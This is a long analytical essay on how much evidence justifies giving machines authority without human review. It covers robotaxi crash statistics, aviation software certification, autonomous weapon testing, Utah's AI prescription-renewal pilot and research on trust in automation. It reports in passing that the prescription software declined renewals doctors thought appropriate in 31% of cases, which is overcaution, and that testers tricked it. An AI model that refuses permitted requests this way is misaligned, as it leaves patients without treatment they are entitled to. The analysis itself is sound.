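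*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with a changed interface. In it, 72 trained doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, again with errors planted in three. Doctors who saw a reminder of the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. But the ratings came from three other AI models. If those models can spot the errors, a hospital might get much of the benefit by using them to block faulty advice before any doctor sees it.

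More time can help too, but it is easier to give to a radiologist than to the turret operator with a two-second veto.

A more promising repair is to have the supervisor review fewer decisions. Go back to the software that errs in 1% of scans, where checking everything raised the error rate to 2.4%. Suppose it can flag the 5% of scans it is least sure about, and that half of its errors are among them. The error rate within the flagged scans is then 10%, well above the 3.2% threshold. If the radiologist checks only those, the overall error rate is

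0.5% + 5% × (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.8%

This arrangement is better than the software alone or a radiologist who checks every scan. It works only if the software detects when it is likely to be wrong, which the software in the Uber car did not do. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, but this result is exploratory and doesn't prove that the division was the cause.

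Employers can also measure d and f. Airport scanners already insert images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and record whether the screener notices. A hospital could add old scans with known diagnoses to its radiologists' workload, including some the software had read correctly and some it had misread, and record which readings the radiologists overruled. An army could plant false targets during exercises, preferably at the end of a long, boring shift, but it couldn't safely do so with loaded weapons.

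## How much evidence is needed to justify machine authority

Whether a machine still needs a supervisor depends partly on how often it makes mistakes without one. That is easy to measure for software that misreads one scan in a hundred. It is much harder for a self-driving car, because human drivers in the United States kill someone only about once every 90 million miles. A self-driving car ten times as dangerous would still have a better than even chance of driving five million miles without killing anyone.

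### What a clean record proves

Suppose a machine causes deaths at a constant average rate of r per mile, and each death is independent of the others. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is e^(−rn). As n grows, a machine this dangerous becomes less and less likely to have a clean record, so a clean record is evidence that the true rate is below r. To reach a confidence level C, choose n so that the chance of a clean record at rate r is only 1 − C:

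e^(−rn) = 1 − C

n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ r

To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below r, a machine must operate without a death for −ln(0.05)/r, or about three times the average gap between deaths at that rate. The formula works equally well for flight hours, operations or shots.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. They used the US road death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles:

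3.00 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To support the same claim, the cars would need about 435 million miles if they caused one death along the way, and about 580 million if they caused two.

A 95% confidence level means that a car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would pass the test 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a car which passes has a 95% chance of being safe, since that chance also depends on how likely the car was to be safe before the test.

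### Showing that a machine is better

Driving 275 million miles without a death shows only that a car is no worse than human drivers. Showing that it is better usually takes far more driving, because the test has to distinguish between two similar death rates. Over 5 billion miles, a car that is truly 20% safer would cause about 43 deaths, while human drivers would cause about 54. But chance alone typically moves a count of 43 up or down by six or seven, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to detect. Kalra and Paddock calculated that such a car would have an even chance of being shown to be safer after 5 billion miles, and an 80% chance after 11 billion.

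| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if the car is truly 20% better (80% chance of passing) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Proving that a car is only 5% safer than human drivers would take 215 billion miles of driving, but large improvements are much easier to prove. A similar calculation gives about 580 million miles for a car that would prevent 80% of deaths, because over that distance it would usually cause no more than two deaths, while human drivers would cause six.

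The death rate for human drivers also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved, so a machine that is safer than human drivers in one decade could be less safe than they are in the next.

If the car is safer than human drivers, people will keep dying in crashes it would have avoided while its maker drives enough miles to prove it. Kalra and Paddock suggested that a regulator might instead ask for evidence that a car is at most slightly more dangerous than human drivers, if there are other reasons to expect it to be safer. Meeting that standard takes fewer miles, but some of the cars that meet it will be more dangerous than the drivers they replace.

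### Waymo's 271 million miles

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't test-drive such distances before putting their cars on sale. Waymo has since come close to the shortest of them by carrying passengers. It reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Staff sometimes advise the cars remotely, but nobody sits ready to take the wheel, so the record measures the machine's own driving.

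Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It publishes the differences and percentages, from which the counts follow:

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
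| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat the human figures as exact. Three serious crashes is a small sample, but even the pessimistic end of the interval is far better than the human record.

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and seven with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The difference was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, and its cars can do little to avoid being hit from behind, although braking unexpectedly might make such crashes more likely. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*, a review of the worst crashes in Waymo's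 first 96 million miles, supports the explanation that other drivers are mainly to blame.

### How far to trust the comparison

Waymo collected these data and chose the benchmark, so its choices deserve checking. For example, it raised the human injury figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the expected number would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and the reduction would still be large, at 74% instead of 82%.

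The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act sets a higher standard, the careful and competent driver, but Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The nearest substitute is a study of insurance claims, conducted by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. In 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models, a group that still includes drunk drivers.

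The record covers surface streets in places with little snow, so it provides much less evidence about motorways or winter driving in a city like Minneapolis. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, though crash rates are higher late at night.

Independent researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared federal reports of driverless crashes with police records of crashes by human drivers. The researchers' employer, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), summarised the result in the headline *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. But the institute also pointed out that companies must report their crashes to the government, though not their mileage. Anyone who checks Waymo's crash rate therefore has to rely on the miles that Waymo chooses to publish.

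*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crashes instead of the rate. If a machine is especially good at intersections, for example, intersection crashes should make up a smaller share of its total. The paper's results are consistent with Waymo's, but a mix can't show whether the total is lower, because a car that had twice as many crashes of every kind would have the same mix.

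Zipper (2026) was more sceptical in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. The claim in his title is still right for robotaxis in general and for deaths, but it is now hard to defend for injury crashes on the streets where Waymo operates.

### Can anyone compare deaths yet?

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its total is almost exactly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. The figure is also based on the national death rate, which includes motorways, rural roads and motorcycles. If people cause fewer deaths per mile on the streets where Waymo drives, the company needs more miles.

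When deaths are this rare, the rules for counting them matter a great deal. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). If Waymo counts every fatal crash its cars are involved in, as it does with injuries, this death counts even if the robotaxi could not have prevented it. A researcher who excluded it would also have to exclude similar deaths from the data on human drivers, and police data often lack the detail needed to identify them.

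Simulation offers some indirect evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software doesn't make the mistakes people make, but it can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make, because the sample contained only human drivers' crashes.

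### When the software changes

The exposure formula assumes that the machine does not change over the course of the record. Waymo's cars have run many versions of its software. The company pools the data from all of them, correctly noting that smaller samples would give less certain results, but a good average can hide one bad version.

Waymo drove about 175 million miles in the year to June 2026, or nearly 15 million a month. Suppose a new version runs for one month and nobody dies. At 95% confidence, its death rate could still be as high as

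3.00 ÷ 15 million = 20 per 100 million miles

which is 18 times the national human rate. Injuries give an earlier warning. At its usual rate, Waymo would have about ten injury crashes in that month, and a version twice as dangerous would have about twenty. So the company could probably notice within weeks that an update had doubled its injuries, but not that it had doubled its deaths.

Some dangerous behaviour doesn't appear in crash statistics. In 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. The company reported no collisions, and said it had fully deployed a fix by 17 November. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that almost a year later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, and said that most of the reported incidents had happened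 after the fix. Waymo's fleet drove a great many miles in that year, so the fix may still have made such incidents rarer, but it didn't end them.

In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A car may illegally pass a school bus a hundred times without hitting a child, and its injury record would still look excellent.

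A driving record from before an update is still some evidence if engineers have good reason to think the update changed little. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher's post to a mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock considered only a car's miles. Everyone who builds a car takes precautions, so the driving record adds to whatever confidence people already had.

Suppose a new car is either as deadly as a human driver or ten times safer, and it drives 100 million miles without a death. The chance of that is 34% for the deadlier car and 90% for the safer one. Someone who began 50% sure that the car was the safer kind should now be

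(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.34) ≈ 73%

sure. Someone who began 90% sure, because the design and tests were convincing, should now be 96% sure. The second person needs fewer miles, but only if the original 90% was justified. As the post concedes, strong claims remain hard to prove, and confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

### One failure in a billion hours

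Aviation regulators rely openly on this earlier kind of confidence. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such failure must have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less, and no single fault may cause it. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the number comes from. The goal is less than one fatal accident from system failures per 10 million hours, and designers assume that a large aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically:

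1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion

No manufacturer could prove this by flying, because the exposure formula requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined two apparent ways around the problem. The first is to find and fix bugs, then extrapolate from the falling error rate. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend had continued, the program would have reached the aviation target after 23 bugs were fixed, but finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years of testing.

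The second is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers given the same task tend to make mistakes in the same difficult parts of it. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Proving that three versions almost never fail together takes as much testing as proving that one almost never fails. An army that varied the software in its weapons to keep them from all making the same mistake would face the same problem.

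Since testing can't provide the proof, the FAA also examines how the manufacturer designed the system. Engineers list the ways it could fail and rate how bad each would be. They then show that the design contains each fault before it spreads, and back this up with ground, flight or simulator tests where necessary. For complex software, the manufacturer must also show that its requirements are complete and correct and that the finished system meets them, with stricter checks where a failure would do more harm. The FAA doesn't accept a calculated probability by itself, because the assumptions behind it are too uncertain.

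This process makes serious errors less likely but doesn't measure how many remain. It also works better when engineers can write down fairly completely what a machine should do. They can do this for a fuel valve, but not for a neural network that has to recognise a pedestrian in a Halloween costume.

The FAA is more lenient about pilots. It considers the probability of a crew error infeasible to calculate. If a warning is easy to recognise and the workload isn't excessive, a safety analysis may assume that the pilots respond correctly. Manufacturers have to check that the assumption is reasonable, sometimes in a simulator, but they don't have to show that pilots fail below a given rate. A system that replaced the pilot wouldn't get this allowance, so it could face a much stricter standard than the pilot did.

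### Three thousand trials of a weapon

For a weapon, the natural unit is an occasion on which it could attack the wrong target. To show with 95% confidence that it does so less than once in 1,000 occasions, its developers need

3.00 ÷ 0.001 ≈ 3,000 trials

without a wrongful attack. A single error raises the number to about 4,700. By the standards of self-driving cars this is a small amount of testing, and for a gun turret that shoots cheap drones it may even be affordable. It is also a modest achievement: a weapon at the limit would still make about 50 wrongful attacks in 50,000 engagements.

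The number of trials needed to show that a machine makes fewer errors than people depends on how often people err. Fewer than 20 trials without an error would be enough to show that a system did better than the Patriot crews of 2003, who hit friendly aircraft in two of 11 engagements. For most tasks, though, nobody has measured how often soldiers attack the wrong target, so there is no human error rate to compare against.

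The trials must also resemble wartime conditions and differ from one another. Suppose testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each. The software will tend to make the same choice every time it is given the same scene, so those 3,000 runs may provide little more evidence than 30 trials. If the software made no errors, the test would then show only that its error rate was below about 10%.

Enemies make this problem much worse, because they will study a weapon to find out how to make it fail, whereas other drivers don't study a robotaxi to make it crash. A test measures the average error rate over conditions that the testers chose, but in a war the enemy chooses many of the conditions. Suppose that a turret normally mistakes friendly drones for hostile ones once in 10,000 encounters, but that a certain pattern of radio interference raises this to one in five. If the interference occurs in only one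 of the 3,000 trials, the turret will probably pass with no errors. Once the enemy discovers the weakness and uses the interference every day, the turret will attack one friendly drone in five.

The Pentagon's directive already requires tests that include enemy countermeasures, and the Senate committee's draft defence bill refers to "adaptive adversaries", as Liang reported. Testers can usefully hire a team to attack the weapon, but that team has only weeks and a limited budget, while a real enemy can keep trying throughout the war and may have captured a working turret.

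### Who decides whether the weapon was right

On a test range, the testers know what every target is because they put it there. After a real attack, investigators have to find out who the dead were. The site may be behind enemy lines, and the two sides may disagree about whether a man carrying a radio was a fighter. Even a low error rate in these judgments can make the result unreliable. If investigators misclassify 1% of 3,000 engagements, they will make 30 mistakes while looking for about three wrongful attacks.

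An army could collect evidence more easily by having a weapon choose targets without firing, while people decide whether to shoot. The Bullfrog turret could do this now, because its operator approves every shot. Each recommendation would show what the turret would have done alone. But an operator with two seconds to decide mostly relies on the turret's own label, so their agreement is weak evidence that the turret was right. Someone with more time and data from other sensors would have to check the recordings afterwards.

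Armies keep most of their records secret, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis as they can with Waymo's crashes. The Senate draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses would be especially useful because, like minor injuries on the road, they happen much more often than deaths. But to calculate a rate, the repository would also need to include the number of engagements. The IIHS found the same kind of gap in the reporting rules for driverless cars.

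The Pentagon has reduced its capacity for independent testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. He also ordered it to stop using contractors, and said the changes would remove redundant work and save more than $300 million a year. The two-thirds budget cut proposed in 2026 would weaken the office further, while the Senate draft would make it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected.

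A smaller office means fewer people outside the armed services to question whether trials were realistic and whether the testers counted errors properly. It doesn't necessarily mean fewer trials, because the services run most operational tests themselves. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the number of trials or the error rate for any autonomous weapon it has approved.

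## How authority is widened in stages and withdrawn

A machine can't build up a record of working alone until somebody lets it work alone. Regulators often get around this by granting authority in small steps and letting the machine's record at one step count towards the next. Staged authority of this kind needs six parts:

1. a bounded task, such as renewing existing prescriptions but never starting new ones
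2. a measured record of how well the machine does the task
3. a threshold that the record has to meet
4. a wider permission, which the machine gets if it meets the threshold
5. continued monitoring under the wider permission
6. a trigger for taking the permission back

A machine can advance just by handling enough cases, however badly, if there is no threshold for its performance. Officials also need a set trigger for withdrawing authority, or they have to decide in the middle of a scandal how much failure justifies it. Utah and California have both tried staged authority on the public, and both were vague about the threshold and the trigger.

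### Utah's prescription trial

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let software renew prescriptions. A patient pays the company Doctronic $4, proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers a chatbot's questions about symptoms, side effects and other medicines. The software checks a prescription database, then either approves another 30, 60 or 90 days of the drug or passes the case to a doctor. It covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It cannot prescribe a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

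Utah law still reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but the state runs a "regulatory sandbox", in which officials agree not to enforce certain rules against a company for a limited time. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

News reports said that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software acted alone. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) credited this to Politico, and Fortune (2026) described the same rule. The contract is looser. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite its title, counts the first 250 patients in total:

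| Stage | Patients | What doctors do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 250 | Review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Review every decision afterwards |
| 3 | All later ones | Review 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also gives the limit as 250 patients. Doctronic may have chosen the stricter rule of 250 reviews per drug class itself, and the trial's slow progress suggests that it did. Seven months after the launch, the trial was still in its first stage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. By the end of September the service had received 2,317 requests, probably from more than 250 people. The contract sorts its drugs into nine classes, so the stricter rule would require up to 9 × 250 = 2,250 reviews before the software could renew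 all of them alone.

### What 250 clean cases show

Suppose the doctors review 250 renewals and find no errors. By the same formula that applies to driverless miles, the highest error rate still consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is

3.00 ÷ 250 = 1.2%

Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the service in its first year. At 20,000 renewals, an error rate of 1.2% would mean 240 mistakes. Many would do little harm, because the patient is usually taking the drug already, but the drugs it can renew include blood thinners and drugs for irregular heartbeat.

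The reported rule is much safer than the written one because it puts an upper limit of 1.2% on the error rate in every class. Under the written rule, if 250 patients are spread evenly over nine classes, each class gets about 28, and 28 cases without an error can't rule out an error rate of 10% in that class.

The second stage would lower the overall upper limit on the error rate to 0.24% if all 1,250 cases were free of errors, but at that stage doctors would be finding mistakes after the pharmacy had the prescription. The third stage is a weak check. If the software handled 1,000 renewals a month and got 1% of them wrong, a monthly review of 50 would find no errors in about 61% of months, and a review of 100 would find none in about 37%.

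The contract also has no pass mark. It lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but a bad result doesn't automatically stop the trial from moving on. A separate Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, does have a pass mark. Doctors must agree with Legion's software in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Four disagreements in 250 are still consistent with a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%, but the pass mark at least makes it clear when a company has failed.

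### What the doctors found

Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases. In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review them agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

Doctronic publicises the 97% figure, which is generous because a case counts as agreement unless both doctors object. The software would fall short of Legion's 98% mark on either figure.

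Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises later figures from a report by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests from January to September. Among the reviewed renewals, 13 raised safety concerns on which both doctors disagreed with the AI. If all 13 were among the requests it completed, the rate was about 2.2% or a little more. The first stage is meant to catch such cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, about three months into the trial, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents. It also reports that outside testers found weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the system.

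*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that Utah officials prepared for the medical licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, which no doctor would reach either. But agreement doesn't show that a decision is correct, since two doctors can make the same mistake.

When the software declined to renew a prescription, doctors thought it overly cautious 31% of the time. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would probably help patients, but it would also change the machine, and the cautious version's record is weak evidence of how often the looser one will be wrong. The contract bases its stages on the number of patients since the start of the trial, not since the last change to the software.

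### The objections

Members of Utah's medical licensing board learned of the trial from the news. Eleven of them asked the state to halt it. Each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote, because doses, side effects and other medicines change. At the time, five AI specialists oversaw the programme, and none of them was a doctor, as Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

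The state declined. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) called the agreement a "controlled test" and pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the state found the platform to be "operating safely at the standard of care". The state's response is a good answer for the first stage, but the board's worry applies mainly to the later stages, when no doctor will review a refill before the patient gets the drug. The state has since set up a working group with the board and recruited clinicians to check Doctronic's data.

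A more damaging objection is that the software may not have access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. Jaiswal and colleagues noted in JAMA Internal Medicine in August that public documents don't show that it does. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need regular blood tests. The software asks patients whether they have had their tests, but patients forget, and some don't know the results.

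This gap also weakens the trial's evidence, because the reviewing doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient doesn't know that their kidneys are failing. The software approves the renewal, the doctor sees the same answers and approves it too, and the trial records an agreement. Only someone who compared a sample of renewals with the patients' full medical records would find the mistake. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered in May whether to make access to existing records a condition of the trial, and the state's slides list better record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

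Doctronic's founders respond that "the status quo is the biggest risk", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. They say that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. But the company attributes only about 30% of nonadherence to difficulty getting the prescription. If deaths follow the same proportion, that is about 37,500 a year, and quicker renewals would prevent only some of them. The argument is right in principle, since a patient who runs out of heart medicine is in danger too. But the state doesn't have robust evidence of benefit yet because it scheduled most measurements of benefit for the later stages, so it may widen the software's authority before it knows whether the service helps patients.

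Either side can end the contract at any time and for any reason, but no error rate or number of complaints obliges the state to act. The contract also expires after 12 months unless the state extends it, which is a useful safeguard because someone has to decide to continue the trial. Officials have also made smaller corrections, such as removing one drug from the list.

### A residency for software

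Utah is already widening its AI physician experiment. By October its pilots included Legion, Nolla and August AI as well as Doctronic, and two large health systems had joined (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals and suggest a "digital residency", in which the FDA would first evaluate a system, the state would then monitor it through a period of practice, and the state's licensing division would police it after that.

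Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose a similar progression through three levels of autonomy. The system first only flags problems, then makes recommendations that a person reviews, and finally acts directly in a few defined situations under continued supervision. They argue that autonomy "must be earned through accumulated evidence". For the last step they ask for convincing confirmation of safe and stable behaviour, but a regulator would still have to set the numerical threshold.

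A digital residency, modelled on a junior doctor's, would need a rule about which updates require the software to repeat it. A company can replace its software overnight, whereas a doctor changes little in the week after finishing a residency.

### California and the Cruise crash

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them with nobody at the wheel, and opening them to public use. In 2025 it proposed the same three permits for heavy trucks. A separate state commission decides whether a company may charge passengers. In 2023 the department's rules set no maximum crash rate, and the department relied heavily on a company's own statement that its cars were ready for the next stage.

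Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, moved through these stages quickly. It got its permit for driverless testing in 2020 and began charging for driverless rides in 2022. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the department asked the company to halve its fleet, which it did.

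On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull the car over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

The department suspended Cruise's two driverless permits on 24 October. It said that the cars weren't safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play all of it, that internet problems had probably interfered, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging out loud.

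The suspension returned Cruise to an earlier stage, in which it could test only with safety drivers. Cruise also chose to stop running its driverless cars in other states, and it recalled all 950 of its vehicles to change their software. General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

The suspension was justified, even though one crash is very little evidence about a crash rate. The crash revealed a fault in software that the whole fleet ran, and any of those cars might have done the same thing with a person underneath. The incomplete account was arguably worse, because a staged permit depends on a record that the company itself supplies. If the company leaves out the worst part of its worst crash, officials have reason to doubt the rest of the record.

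California has since filled some of the gaps. A law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send a company a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Under its 2025 draft rules, the department could formally limit a fleet's size, area, hours or weather conditions without suspending it.

The draft would also require 50,000 miles of testing before an ordinary car could move up a stage, and 500,000 for a heavy truck. Showing that a car is no worse than human drivers takes 3.9 million miles without an injury crash, and the minimum for cars is just over 1% of that. A minimum like this can weed out very unsafe cars, but it can't show that the others are safe. Waymo's much longer record is far better evidence, but Waymo could only get it by letting its cars drive alone.

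### Lee and See on calibrated trust

Officials and the public usually come to trust or distrust a machine without calculating confidence limits. John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) gives the standard account of how this trust forms. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

Besides calibration, Lee and See asked how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability and how specific it is. If a machine improves from 90% to 99% accuracy and its user's trust hardly changes, the trust has poor resolution. A pharmacist's trust in Doctronic's software is too general if it is equal for allergy tablets and blood thinners when the software is worse at one of them. Staged authority needs specific trust most of all, because each permission covers a particular task.

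People base their trust in a machine on what it has done, how it works and what its makers intended it for. They form this trust partly by reasoning, but also by analogy and feeling. A regulator's threshold reflects only what the machine has done.

### Losing trust and getting it back

Algorithm aversion got its name from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. In some of their experiments, people could bet on either a statistical model's or a person's forecasts of how business students would perform. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also watched it beat the human forecaster. In their review of the research, Horowitz and colleagues write that people lose confidence in an algorithm that makes mistakes faster than in a person who does.

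But people don't always start out suspicious of algorithms. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are consistent if people start with high expectations and are disappointed when they see an algorithm make a mistake.

In a later study, Dietvorst and his co-authors found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A human veto may appeal to people partly because it makes them comfortable with a machine, whether or not the vetoes improve the decisions.

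Trust can recover after an error, but slowly. Lee and Neville Moray (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant whose pump sometimes failed. Their trust fell after a fault and recovered gradually over later runs. In similar work, Bonnie Muir and Moray (1996) found that a small, unpredictable fault could reduce trust more than a large, constant one. This is quite rational, because an operator can correct for a pump that always delivers 10% too little.

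People sometimes keep trusting a machine after seeing it fail. Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide people to a room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had just seen it get lost. The experiment was small, and people in a real fire might behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that a machine's bad record will make its users careful.

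Soldiers' trust can depend on things that have little to do with performance. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed the controllers on the ground who direct air strikes near friendly troops and found that they tended to prefer aircraft with a pilot on board to drones. The controllers thought that a pilot on board had more "skin in the game" and would do better, but Horowitz and colleagues say there was no evidence of this. Other military personnel disputed the findings and said that troops were learning to trust drones. Human pilots flew the drones too, so the controllers' preference wasn't about machine judgment.

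### Delegating triage

In 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme called In the Moment to study decisions that have no agreed right answer. Its main example was triage. After an explosion, a medic with one tourniquet may have to choose between a badly wounded soldier and a civilian who is less badly wounded and more likely to live. Experienced medics would disagree, so nobody can score a machine by counting its correct answers. The programme proposed to measure how trusted medics weigh such choices, build software that weighs them the same way, and test whether people would be willing to delegate to it.

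*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu and colleagues, 2024) covers the middle step. The researchers wrote 62 triage scenarios and labelled the options by six attributes, including fairness, aversion to risk and "moral desert", which is whether a casualty's own conduct should affect their priority. They told language models which attributes to favour and found that these instructions could steer the models' choices. The models, such as Llama 2, were far weaker than current ones. The experiments tested whether a model's choices matched a set of values, but not whether a medic would hand over a decision or whether more patients would live.

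The programme's basic idea is reasonable where values are the issue. A medic who thinks blame should play no part in triage has good reason to refuse a machine that treats the bomber last, but another medic might prefer that machine. Their trust would show which machine matches their values, but an army would still have to decide whose values may determine who gets the tourniquet. It would also need separate evidence that the software can distinguish a severed artery from a shallow cut.

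### Should authority follow trust?

People's trust in a machine can rise without any new evidence, so rising trust alone is not enough reason to give the machine more authority. A pharmacist who has seen 50 uneventful AI prescription renewals will probably feel at ease with them, although 50 clean cases can't rule out an error rate of 6%. After another year with the software, the pharmacist will feel even more at ease and may have stopped checking the renewals. Public surveys have the same weakness, since people can get used to driverless cars without ever seeing a crash statistic.

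Trust can also fall much further than the evidence does. Suppose that software has made 1,250 decisions without an error and then makes one that kills somebody. At 95% confidence, the highest plausible error rate goes from

3.00 ÷ 1,250 ≈ 0.24%

to

4.74 ÷ 1,251 ≈ 0.38%

That change is real but modest. If the software was clearly better than doctors before the death, it may well still be better afterwards, and switching it off could kill more people than it saves.

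This calculation assumes that the error is one more random result of the same process. But an error may reveal a fault that will recur under the same conditions, or show that the company's earlier reports were unreliable. Cruise's crash did both. After a vivid failure, investigators should therefore find out which kind of error it was before officials decide how much authority to take away. A temporary suspension can be sensible while they investigate, particularly if every copy of the machine may have the fault.

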